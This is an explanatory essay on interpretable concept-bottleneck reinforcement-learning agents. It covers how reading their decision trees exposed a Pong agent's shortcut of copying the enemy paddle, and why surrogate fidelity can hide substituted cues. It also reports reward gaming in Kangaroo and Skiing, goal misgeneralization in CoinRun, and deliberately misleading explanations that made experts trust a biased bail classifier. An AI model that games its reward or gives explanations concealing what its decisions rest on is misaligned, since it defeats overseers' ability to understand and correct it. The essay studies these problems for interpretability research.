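# How the choice of concepts limits which shortcuts an interpretable agent policy can reveal

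## Agent policies written in named concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action and sometimes collects a reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy π gives, for every state s, a probability for each available action. When the state is a video-game screen, the policy is usually a deep neural network that uses many numerical weights to turn pixels into joystick moves. A person who looks at those weights learns almost nothing about why the agent moved left.

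Some researchers build agents whose policies people can read. Such a policy is written in a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of named features and relations such as the height of a ball or the distance between two paddles. For example, a rule might tell the agent to move its paddle up if the ball is more than ten pixels above it. Readable rules are useful partly because an agent can score well for a bad reason.

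### Good scores, wrong reasons

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with success in training but that the designers did not intend the agent to use. It fails when that correlation no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched category, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. Test scores cannot distinguish these rules if the test pictures come from the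 same source as the training pictures.

Agents can also learn shortcuts. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still skillfully avoiding obstacles. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the training score could not show which one the agents had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

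More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. But somebody has to suspect the coin's position before varying it, and there are many other things one might vary. Shortcuts also arise without specially arranged training levels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' performance dropped sharply, while people's did not. The researchers read the drops as evidence of consistent reliance on shortcuts. A researcher can infer from such a drop that the agent depended on something the change disturbed, but identifying it takes more work. Readable rules are supposed to save that work.

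### From state to objects to relations to action

Most readable agents of this sort use a design from image classification called a concept bottleneck, in which named concepts are the only route from input to decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies models of the form f(g(x)). The function g turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into values for a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The function f computes the final answer, in this case the severity of arthritis, from those values alone. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can therefore overwrite that value and see how the answer changes.

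The constraint had only a small effect on accuracy. With ten concepts for the X-rays, the better variants of the bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues trained had an error of 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. With 112 concepts for identifying birds, the best variant misclassified 19.9% of the pictures, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

An agent needs more than a list of attributes, since what it should do often depends on how things stand to one another and how they move. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, built concept bottleneck policies for teams of agents. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put two bottlenecks in a row, one for objects and one for relations between them, and called the result Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents,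 or SCoBots. The whole policy is one chain:

state → objects → relations → action

SCoBots are object-centric policies, which means they receive a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. The object extractor ω produces this list from the last few frames of the game, s. The next step, μ, computes relations by applying a set F of relation functions, each a fixed formula over one or more objects. The action selector ρ then picks the move, so the full policy is π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s), F)).

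Suppose ω outputs a ball at (80, 100), which was at (76, 97) one step earlier, and a paddle at (140, 110), with y measured down from the top of the screen. The relation functions then give the ball a velocity of (4, 3) and a speed of √(4² + 3²) = 5 pixels per step, and they place the paddle 60 pixels to the right of the ball and 10 below it. If ρ contains the rule "move up if the paddle is more than 4 pixels below the ball", the agent moves up. One of these agents actually uses a similar rule in the game Skiing, where it steers right when the signed horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

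The full stock of concepts that Delfosse and colleagues made available is short enough to print.

| Concept | Kind | Value |
|---|---|---|
| class | property | what the object is (player, ball, ghost) |
| position | property | x and y on the screen |
| position history | property | x and y now and one step before |
| size | property | height and width |
| orientation | property | the way the object faces, where the game has this |
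| RGB | property | the object's most common colour values |
| distance | relation | gap between two objects along x and along y |
| Euclidean distance | relation | straight-line gap between two objects |
| speed | relation | pixels moved per step |
| velocity | relation | movement per step, with direction |
| trajectory | relation | projection of one object onto another's path |
| centre | relation | midpoint of the shortest line between two objects |
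| colour | relation | name of the colour, such as red |
| top k | filter | keeps only the k objects nearest the player |

The paper's main text includes size in its list, but the appendix of definitions omits it. This small inconsistency will confuse readers who want to know exactly what a policy could have used.

People fixed this list. Although the formal description counts F among the policy's parameters, the learning algorithm never adds or removes functions, and the paper describes the set as predetermined in one place and user-defined in another. A person can also prune the set for a particular game, producing what Delfosse and colleagues call guided agents. Their guided agents for nine Atari games never use RGB values, colour names or Euclidean distance, and keep trajectory only for Tennis. Choosing concepts by hand is normal in the field. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting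 Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the complaint that practitioners have to do this, and *CDE* (2025) makes a similar complaint about SCoBots and related methods.

The earlier choice of what counts as an object is easier to overlook. SCoBots take their objects from a tool that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues built for Atari games (*OCAtari*, 2023). In these experiments, the tool computes the objects' positions and other properties from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which is faster than detecting them on the screen. It defines objects as small elements that the agent can interact with. The walls in Pong and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man count as background, so they never reach the relation functions. The SCoBots paper names mazes as a limit of the approach.

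Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots match or beat agents trained on pixels in all nine games, though their table of scores is slightly less consistent. In Seaquest, the guided agents average 2,411 points against 837 for the pixel agents. In Boxing, the guided agents score only 69.0 against 90.3 for the pixel agents, while the unguided version scores 97.1. With three training runs per game, the safest conclusion is that the bottleneck does not generally ruin play.

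### How the tree gets made

A decision tree would be an ideal action selector for readability. Each node compares one concept with a threshold, and each path from the top to a leaf ends in an action. The comparisons along these paths are the displayed rules. But trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, because the usual methods improve a policy through many small adjustments to its weights, and a tree has no such weights. Delfosse and colleagues therefore first train a small neural network (two layers of 64 units, 20 million frames of play) that takes the concepts as input, and then train a tree to imitate it.

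The imitation step uses VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). The trained policy, called the oracle, plays some games, and VIPER fits a decision tree to the recorded pairs of states and oracle actions. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead it into states that the oracle would rarely have reached. VIPER records the action the oracle would have chosen in each of these states, adds the new pairs to the old ones and fits another tree. It repeats this for a set number of rounds and keeps the best tree.

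What distinguishes VIPER from plain imitation is the weight it gives each state. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after action a in state s if the oracle takes over from there, and V(s) the total if the oracle also chooses the first action. VIPER draws states for the tree's training data in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a,

that is, in proportion to what the worst possible mistake would cost. Take two invented states. In one, the three moves are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8, so w = 0.2. In the other the ball is about to slip past and the moves are worth 10, 2 and 0, so w = 10. The second state turns up fifty times as often in the tree's training data. This keeps trees small. On Pong, Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score from a tree of 769 nodes, where imitation without the weights needed 7,967. They wanted small trees for formal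 verification. A human reader can follow a single path through 769 nodes easily enough, but will hardly take in the whole.

### Reading the agent or reading its imitation

Unlike a SCoBots tree, the Pong tree in that experiment lacked some of the information available to its oracle, a deep network that played from images. The tree received only the ball's position and velocity and a few quantities describing the agent's own paddle, while the oracle could also see the opponent's paddle on the screen. Both policies scored a perfect 21. If the network did use the opponent's paddle, reading the tree could not have revealed this. Delfosse and colleagues later found that the performance of pixel-trained Pong agents does collapse when the opponent becomes invisible.

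A surrogate is an interpretable model fitted to imitate an existing policy. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most interpretable methods in the field build surrogates by extracting policies from black-box ones. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021), for example, fits an ensemble of 100 trees over the game's sprites (small movable images) to imitate a deep agent called Rainbow.

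The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy output the same action. *ReShap* (2026) reports the same measure for trees and two kinds of regression model. Fidelity is useful, but a surrogate that always outputs the same action can score 100%. This could have happened in two games where *ReShap* leaves out one of the regression models because the original agent's recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. Fidelity also counts all states equally. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which a policy that differs from the oracle in only one state earns no reward, while another that differs in almost every state earns nearly the full reward.

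A more serious problem is that fidelity depends on which states are checked. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and those agents kept heading for the corner after the cheese had moved. In a simplified, invented version, the room has 10 by 10 squares and no inner walls, and the cheese is at (10, 10). A policy that works from pixels moves right until it reaches column 10, then up. The surrogate is a decision tree whose concepts include the cheese's position relative to the agent but nothing about the room. It moves right if the cheese is further right, and up otherwise. The two policies agree on all 99 squares without cheese, so fidelity is 100%, even though the tree describes an agent that seeks the cheese and the pixel policy does not use the cheese's position. If the cheese is moved to (4, 7), the policies agree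 only in columns 1 to 3 and column 10, which is 40 of the 99 squares.

This could not have happened if the agent itself had received only the cheese's relative position. An object-centric policy receives only concept values, so it must treat two screens with the same values alike. SCoBots have this property. Their tree imitates a network, but that network takes the same named concepts as input, and the tree itself plays in the evaluations. The optional "residual link", which bypasses the relation functions, also passes on only listed object properties. A pixel policy, by contrast, may act differently on two screens that are identical when described in a surrogate's vocabulary, and then the surrogate must be wrong about at least one of them.

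That makes the object-centric policy much better to inspect, but it does not make its rules complete. A listed value may carry more information than its name suggests, and a cue may exist only in how several listed values combine. So with either arrangement, a reader has to ask what an agent can depend on that the displayed rules don't show.

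## How reading the rules exposed a shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues found a shortcut in Atari's Pong by reading an agent's decision tree, and then confirmed it by experiment. In Pong, two paddles move up and down in front of their goals and knock a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right paddle, and the game's program controls the left one, which researchers call the enemy. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the agent's final score (its points minus the enemy's) lies between −21 and 21.

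Pong was one of the researchers' nine games, with three training runs of 20 million frames each. The concept values came from the console's memory, so errors in locating the ball or paddles are unlikely to explain anything odd in the policies. The researchers tested the best version from each run over 20 episodes. The Pong agents averaged 17.2 points, compared with 16.4 for agents trained on pixels, 14.6 for the human reference and −20.7 for an agent that presses buttons at random, so the scores gave no reason to suspect a problem.

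### A rule about the enemy's paddle

For one game state, the paper shows the path through the tree that leads to the agent's action. The path depends on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agent ignores the ball's position, "at least to a certain degree". The hedge is appropriate because one path covers only some states, and the tree may test the ball's position in others.

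Lining up with the opponent's paddle works as a way to return the ball because the game moves that paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The paddle's height therefore closely tracks the ball's. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line, was 99.6%. Two other measures, which depend only on the order of the values, were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall). Setting ties aside, the Kendall figure means that for about 98 in 100 pairs of recorded moments, the opponent's paddle was higher in the moment when the ball was higher.

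These figures come from games played by a random agent, which loses nearly every point. A good agent wins points by getting the ball past the enemy, and the ball and the enemy's paddle are apart when that happens, so the correlation is probably a little lower in a good agent's games. This would hardly discourage the shortcut, because the agent has nothing left to do once the ball has passed the enemy.

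It is less clear why the agents learned to rely on the enemy's paddle when the ball's position was also available. Delfosse and colleagues note that the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the paddle a more reliable guide, but they report no test of this. The explanation also seems to fit pixel agents better than SCoBots, which got their positions from the game's memory.

Work on pixel agents gives this some support. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, built their own version of Pong for an interactive exhibit. They guessed that a more visible ball could serve the same purpose for the agent as an opponent that tracks the ball. When they enlarged the ball from 2 pixels across to 6, they got their best agent, which could compete with a person.

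### Hiding the enemy and freezing it

A rule that mentions the enemy's paddle is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but the agent might still play well without seeing the paddle. To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible without changing how it played. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play. A random agent's average is close to the lowest possible score, so none of the three runs can have gone well. The pixel agents' scores collapsed too, including those of some agents trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm.

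Hiding the enemy removes the information in its position, but it also gives the agent an input unlike anything in training, and an agent could fail for that reason alone. Freezing the enemy is a more precise test. Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, and whenever its value shows that the ball is heading towards the agent, they overwrite the enemy's height with its previous value. The enemy stays visible and looks normal, but its height no longer tracks the ball's.

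As a made-up example, suppose the enemy hits the ball at height 60 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 140. In the ordinary game, the enemy moves to about 140 along with the ball, so an agent that copies the enemy's height ends up in the right place. If the enemy freezes at 60, that agent waits at 60 and misses the ball, while an agent that follows the ball is unaffected.

The trained agents' scores dropped in this test as well. The drop can't be due to a harder game, because when Blüml and colleagues had people practise ordinary Pong and then play against the frozen enemy, the players' scores went up. According to a project page at TU Darmstadt, where most of these researchers work, the pixel agents also choose counterintuitive actions.

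Anyone can now run this check. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, includes the frozen enemy under the name "lazy_enemy". *JAXtari* (2026) offers it too, along with an enemy that moves at random.

Neuwirth and Riley had suspected the same shortcut in 2021, without readable rules or a list of concepts. They trained agents against an opponent that always tracked the ball, and these agents often reached the full 21 points. But the agents did no better than random button presses against people, or against an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved at random. Neuwirth and Riley proposed that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. They also noted that a new opponent leads to states the agents never met in training, and their experiment could not separate the two explanations.

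Delfosse and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe the problem as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley, who needed an agent that could play visitors to an exhibit, had already found the failure by accident when they changed its opponent. The tree showed Delfosse and colleagues a specific relation to investigate, so they knew what to change in the game. They could then try the same change on pixel agents, whose rules nobody can read.

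### What the importance maps left out

Before these tests, the usual way to inspect a pixel agent was an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for their Pong agents, which could not return the ball once the opponent's paddle was invisible. The maps did not reveal this problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, which a good player would also use to follow the ball, position their own paddle and aim the return past the opponent.

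The maps correctly marked the enemy's paddle as important. But the highlights could be the same whether the agent looked at the paddle to aim past it or to locate the ball. Delfosse and colleagues question both whether such maps are faithful to what the network does and whether they are detailed enough. The Pong result supports the second concern much better than the first. Blüml and colleagues go further and argue that changing the game is the only way to expose this kind of dependence in a pixel agent.

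*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) produced quite different maps for a Pong agent that beat the enemy more than 95% of the time. While the ball was approaching, the maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and the ball was not highlighted. After the agent played its winning shot, the highlights centred on the ball. The paper attributes this to the agent exploiting the game's determinism. The two sets of maps come from different agents, so both may be accurate. Still, neither would have led a viewer to suspect that one paddle was standing in for the ball.

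A rule about the vertical distance between the paddles is more informative because it includes both the relation and the resulting move. A reader can see that the agent moves towards the enemy's height, which makes little sense as a way of aiming past the enemy. The move works because the enemy follows the ball, but this appears nowhere in the tree. Delfosse and colleagues found it by watching how the enemy moves.

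### Taking the enemy off the list

To remove the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues took the enemy off the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents could still use the positions and velocities of the ball and their own paddle, and the distances between them. They scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, against 17.2 before the change. The reported uncertainty is nearly 2 points either way, so these scores do not show whether an agent relied on the enemy.

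The new agents also played well with the enemy invisible, but this was guaranteed once they could play the ordinary game, because their inputs don't change when the enemy disappears. The score of 17.5 is more informative. It shows that the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough for good play, so the original agents didn't need the shortcut.

Changing the reward also removed the dependence, with the list left as it was. Points in Pong are rare for a beginner, and a random agent wins one only about every 2,230 steps. To speed up learning, the researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, which lowered the figure to about 820 steps. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy. An agent can therefore learn to follow the ball even when the enemy's paddle is on the list. The list made the dependence visible when it arose.

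### The same audit with other lists

The list could expose the shortcut because it included the enemy's paddle as an object and distance as a relation. Unless a person prunes the list, SCoBots apply general functions like distance without anyone deciding beforehand which pairs of objects matter, so the enemy's paddle could show up in the rules even if nobody suspected it was relevant. A careful expert might well have removed it in advance, since good play doesn't require it. The paper even uses the vertical distance between the two paddles as an example of something a user could prune. Removing it would have prevented the shortcut in that agent, but the expert would never have found out about it.

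We can repeat the audit with different lists of concepts in a hypothetical game of Pong. The court has 100 possible heights, numbered from the top, and a pixel agent moves up if the enemy's paddle is above its own and down otherwise. During ordinary play, the ball is always 2 steps below the enemy's paddle. One reader inspects a policy trained on listed concepts, while another inspects a surrogate tree for the pixel agent.

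| Concept vocabulary | Reader of a policy trained on concepts | Reader of a surrogate for the pixel agent |
|---|---|---|
| No enemy paddle | Rules about the ball, which are correct | Rules about the ball, which are wrong about the agent |
| All positions, but no distance between paddles | Scattered tests of both paddles' heights, if the policy uses the shortcut | Tests of the enemy's height or the ball's, depending on the fit |
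| Full list | One test of the distance between the paddles, if the policy uses the shortcut | A test of the distance to the enemy or to the ball, depending on the fit |

The surrogate without the enemy's paddle is the most dangerous. Its best rule is to move up if the ball is above the agent's paddle and down otherwise, which is what a designer would hope to read. This rule disagrees with the pixel agent only when the agent's paddle is at one of the 2 heights just below the enemy's, so fidelity is 98% if all heights are equally likely. But if the enemy is frozen at height 20 while the ball is at height 80, the two policies disagree whenever the agent's paddle is between heights 21 and 80, and fidelity drops to 40%. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted may have been unable to reveal this kind of shortcut for the same reason.

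A policy trained on the same short list of concepts can't use the shortcut, because it never receives the enemy's paddle as input. The only drawback for someone reading that policy is that they learn nothing about the shortcut, so they have no reason to test other agents for it.

If the list omits only the distance between the paddles, no single node can test whether one paddle is above the other, so the tree has to approximate the comparison with several nodes. It might sort the enemy's height into ten bands of ten steps and then compare the agent's height with the middle of the band. This takes 9 nodes to separate the bands and 1 more in each band, for a total of 19, whereas the full list needs only 1. The tree would still get the comparison wrong in some states where the paddles are within about 5 steps of each other.

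A patient reader might notice that this tree uses the enemy's height throughout and never the ball's, but a hurried one might give up first. Removing the distance between the paddles from the list of concepts would not remove the shortcut, because the network that the tree imitates can still subtract one paddle's height from the other's. An expert who removes only that distance and keeps the enemy's position may therefore make the problem harder to see without fixing it.

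A longer list can also cause problems when two entries are nearly interchangeable. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used a tool called COMET to search for equations that describe how a game's memory changes from step to step. They gave it about 8,000 steps from one game of Pong played by a person. COMET correctly identified the memory cell for the ball's vertical speed, but it also used that cell as the speed of the enemy's paddle, so the result was easy to read but named the wrong cause. The enemy actually moves according to whether the ball is above or below it, but that rule is more complicated, and the search favours simple equations. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly to check whether the enemy's movement depends on it.

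Surrogates fitted with the full list have the same problem. In the invented court, the distance to the enemy predicts all of the pixel agent's moves and the distance to the ball predicts 98% of them. With enough clean data, the fitting procedure would choose the distance to the enemy. But a real network follows neither rule exactly, and the procedure could easily miss a difference of 2 percentage points, especially if a small tree has to cover many other situations. Adding games with a frozen enemy to the data would help a lot, because the gap grows from 2 points to 60 in the frozen example. The concept-trained policy can be read without these extra games, because its tree chooses the moves.

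### Why the rules didn't settle the Kangaroo case

In Pong, the reward matched what the designers wanted, but the agent relied on a fragile cue to earn it. The problem in Kangaroo is the reward itself. The player controls a mother kangaroo on the bottom floor. According to the game's documentation, quoted by Delfosse and colleagues, she is trying to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. Blüml and colleagues list three ways to collect points: punching enemies, picking up fruit and reaching the joey. Punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch.

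A person reading such an agent's policy can find the conditions under which it punches a monkey, but none of them is obviously wrong. Monkeys throw coconuts and attack the kangaroo, so a player trying to rescue the joey also has reason to punch one that gets too close. The agent is also doing well if judged by reward alone. To call the behaviour a mistake, the reader has to know from the documentation that the goal of the game is the rescue.

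Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for progress towards the joey. It rewards movement to the left or right, alternating between floors to follow the route, and gives a smaller reward for upward movement on every floor. For example, moving 5 pixels in the correct horizontal direction earns 5, while climbing 5 pixels earns 1. The designers had to work out the route themselves and write it into the reward.

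Agents with the added reward completed the level and averaged 4,050 points in the ordinary scoring. Without it, SCoBots averaged 2,777 points and completed the level much less often. The pixel agents did not complete it. The paper's text describes their scores as high, but its table lists only 790 points for them under the settings used for the comparison, well below the human reference of 3,035. The text may be referring to results under older settings, where pixel agents averaged 13,297.

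The added reward probably explains most of the change in level completion, but the guided agents also had fewer actions and a shorter list of concepts, which included only the two objects nearest the player. None of their actions combined the fire button with a direction, and that alone could have made fighting less attractive. An experiment with the added reward and the original concepts and actions would show how much the reward contributed.

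In Skiing, too, a rule can look sensible even when the agent plays badly. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for getting close to the flags the agent was supposed to ski between, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, and the agents trained with it skied down properly. A rule that steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away could belong to either agent, because it only describes how the skier gets between the flags. A reader would have to look at the rest of the policy, or watch the agent play, to find out whether it stops there.

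## Checking for dependence on features that are not on the list

Leaving the enemy's paddle off the list restricts a policy trained on concepts, because the policy must choose its actions using only the listed concepts. A surrogate uses the list only to describe a pixel agent, so the omission distorts the description without restricting the agent.

### What a hard bottleneck rules out

Write c(s) = μ(ω(s), F) for the concept values in state s. A policy trained on hard concepts has the form π(a | s) = ρ(a | c(s)), where ρ gives the probability of each action. If two states have the same concept values, c(s₁) = c(s₂), then

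π(a | s₁) = ρ(a | c(s₁)) = ρ(a | c(s₂)) = π(a | s₂).

Now take any feature U that is not on the list, such as the number on the scoreboard. Among the states with concept values c and scoreboard reading u, the probability of action a is

P(a | c, u) = Σ P(s | c, u) π(a | s) = ρ(a | c) Σ P(s | c, u) = ρ(a | c),

with both sums running over those states. The reading u has dropped out. In the notation of information theory, I(A; U | C) = 0, which means that someone who already knows the concept values cannot predict the action any better by also looking at the scoreboard. This holds however long the list is and however well the training went.

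A concept list rules out dependence on other features only if all information reaches the action selector through the listed concepts. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier concept-based design, for teams of agents, with an optional layer that passes unnamed information to the action selector. They leave this residual channel out of SCoBots so that people can follow the whole decision. Soft concepts can also let in unlisted features, because a concept's score may carry more information than its name suggests.

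Even with hard concepts, the result does not rule out a correlation between the action and an unlisted feature. In ordinary Pong, a policy that follows the ball also moves up and down with the enemy's paddle, because the enemy follows the ball too. Counting how often the agent moves towards the enemy therefore cannot show whether its actions depend on the enemy's position. A test for dependence has to hold the concept values fixed while varying the unlisted feature.

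Some unlisted features can't vary in this way, because the listed ones determine them. The walls in Pong never move, so the ball's height already fixes its distance to each wall. Delfosse and colleagues say in their paper on OCAtari, the tool that supplies SCoBots with their objects, that agents can learn to take the walls into account even though they are not on the list. A reader of the policy would see this as a threshold on the ball's height, with no mention of a wall.

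A test for hidden dependence should use the actions the policy chose rather than the actions the game carried out. In the version of the Atari games used for SCoBots, the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, whatever the policy chose. The actions carried out therefore depend on the previous action even if the policy doesn't.

### Omission and substitution

A policy trained on concepts can use an unlisted feature only as far as the listed values reveal it. A pixel agent can use anything on the screen, and a surrogate's rules may either omit an unlisted feature or replace it with a listed one, depending on how well the list predicts it.

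Suppose a pixel agent for Boxing backs away from its opponent during the last seconds of each round, and the surrogate tree's feature list has no clock. If nothing else on the list indicates the time, the tree cannot reproduce the retreat. If the retreat takes up 8% of the recorded states and the tree chooses the wrong move in all of them, its fidelity is only 92% even if it is right everywhere else. The tree's rules omit the clock, but the reader can tell from the lost 8% that something is wrong.

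If a listed concept and an unlisted feature move together, as the enemy's paddle and the ball do, the fitting procedure can build the tree on the listed concept and lose very little fidelity. The fidelity score then gives no warning that one has been substituted for the other.

We can state the difference in terms of the highest fidelity that any surrogate restricted to the list could reach:

best fidelity = Σ P(c) · max P(a | c),

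where the sum runs over the combinations of concept values and the maximum over actions. Here P(a | c) is the share of states with values c in which the pixel agent chooses a. With the missing clock, the agent sometimes retreats and sometimes attacks at the same concept values, so the maximum falls below 1. In the case of the two Pong cues, nearly every combination goes with a single action, and the sum stays close to 1.

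Fidelity can fall short even when the list captures everything the agent uses, because the agent may pick its moves partly at random or the tree may be too small. To rule out these causes, one can have the agent always take its most probable action and fit a much larger model to the same concepts. If fidelity still falls short with plenty of data, the agent is probably using something that the list doesn't capture.

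None of this transfers from one policy to another. Finding no shortcut in a policy trained on concepts is not evidence that the pixel agent it replaces has none, because the pixel agent learned separately and from different inputs. In Pong, taking the enemy off the list removed the shortcut only in agents trained on the shortened list. Someone who inspects the readable policy but uses the pixel agent may therefore miss shortcuts in the agent they are using.

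### One tree for two different agents

An invented example shows how little fidelity can reveal about substitution. One pixel agent moves towards the enemy's paddle. Another moves towards the ball but slips at random in 2% of frames. The surrogate's list contains only the ball and the player's paddle. In ordinary play, following the ball and following the enemy's paddle give the same move in 98% of frames. When the enemy is frozen, the two rules agree in only 50% of frames, which is the rate expected by chance.

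| | Ordinary game | Frozen enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the enemy-follower | 98% | 50% |
| Fidelity to the ball-follower with slips | 98% | 98% |
| Rule in the tree | move towards the ball | move towards the ball |

Both agents yield the same tree with the same fidelity in the ordinary game, so a reader who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the tree should still think so afterwards. The rule is true of only one agent, and only freezing the enemy tells the two apart.

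Collecting more ordinary frames would not help distinguish the two agents, because the figure is 98% for both. More frames would only reduce its standard error, from about 0.14 percentage points with 10,000 independent frames to about 0.014 with a million.

VIPER would not solve the problem either. The states it adds come from the same game, in which the enemy still tracks the ball. VIPER can give more weight to disagreements that would hurt performance, but the tree still has no concept for the enemy's position.

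Fidelity measured on training states is a reasonable guide to fidelity on similar states, but it cannot rule out substitution. Let δ be the share of training states in which the surrogate and the agent disagree. If no state is more than k times as common in a new situation as in training, they disagree in at most kδ of states there. With δ = 2% and k = 2, the surrogate matches the agent in at least 96% of states. For the disagreement to reach 50%, some states would have to become at least 25 times as common. Freezing the enemy easily causes an increase that large, because it produces arrangements of ball and paddle that rarely or never occur in ordinary play.

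A person who watches the frames in which the tree and the agent disagree might be able to tell the two agents apart. The ball-follower's slips would be scattered across the game, while the enemy-follower would disagree with the tree only when its own paddle is between the heights of the ball and the enemy. The concept values alone would not show this pattern, because none of them describes the enemy.

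Combining results from the original and modified games can hide a failure. If frozen frames make up a tenth of a mixed test set, the overall fidelity to the enemy-follower is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.2%, which many readers would accept. Separate figures of 98% for the original game and 50% for the modified one would make the problem obvious.

A real example of the same problem comes from the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road full of cars. Dillies and colleagues used their tool COMET to search for equations that describe how the cars move. The equation it found included a memory cell that holds −1 during play and changes to 0 when the game ends, which is also when the cars stop. The equation gave correct positions, but when the researchers altered the cell, the cars' speed did not change. The cell had only stood in for a constant. The equation would have kept matching further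 recordings of ordinary play.

### Explanations that replace a forbidden feature

Researchers had described this weakness of surrogates before anyone studied it in Atari agents. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied models that classify people for bail decisions. They asked whether an explanation could closely imitate a classifier that experts should reject and still lead them to trust that classifier.

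They divide features into those a user wants to see in an explanation, those the user doesn't care about, and those the user considers prohibited. An acceptable explanation includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. Their first theorem is that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading in this sense. The surrogate for the cheese-maze agent, which matched the agent on every square in training, was an example.

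Their second theorem gives a condition under which misleading explanations exist. It involves three errors:

- L, the disagreement between the classifier and its best explanation when any feature is allowed;
- ε_R, the disagreement between the classifier and the best model that avoids the prohibited features;
- ε_A, the additional fidelity lost when one explains that second model in an acceptable way.

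The best acceptable explanation is potentially misleading if L + 2ε_R + ε_A is no larger than the disagreement the user will tolerate. The important term is ε_R, which is small when a model can reconstruct the prohibited features from the permitted ones.

The Pong example fits this scheme if we treat the enemy's paddle as prohibited. A tree with the full list could describe the enemy-follower exactly, so L = 0. The best rule without the enemy disagrees with it in 2% of frames, so ε_R = 2%. That rule is already a simple tree, so ε_A = 0. The sum is 4%, so a reader who accepts 95% fidelity will accept a misleading tree. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary here, since the actual disagreement is only 2%.

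To test whether such explanations fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier that used race and gender. They built it from readable rules so that they could also show experts the classifier itself. They then generated an explanation whose rules excluded race and gender and favoured features such as earlier jail terms. Experts from law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation as when they saw the actual rules, because the explanation left out race and gender.

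The bail explanations were deliberately deceptive, which most surrogates for game agents are not. Lakkaraju and Bastani removed the prohibited features from the conditions their algorithm could choose from. A designer who leaves the enemy's paddle off a concept list imposes the same mathematical restriction even without meaning to deceive anyone, perhaps because nobody realized the paddle mattered. The 9.8 figure is specific to one classifier and its audience, and I would not expect a similar figure for Pong. More generally, people judge a model partly by which features its explanation mentions, and a concept list determines which features it can mention.

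### Scoreboards and clouds

If a surrogate can hide an unlisted cue, it helps to know which cues agents pick up in practice. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog and rewarded for moving to the right. Maps of what mattered to the network highlighted the score and timer display in the corner of the screen. The display correlates with progress through a level, so an agent can use it to tell how far along it is and what usually comes next.

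Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the display. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training their ordinary agents. The display was therefore enough for a high training reward, but this result does not show how much the ordinary agents relied on it.

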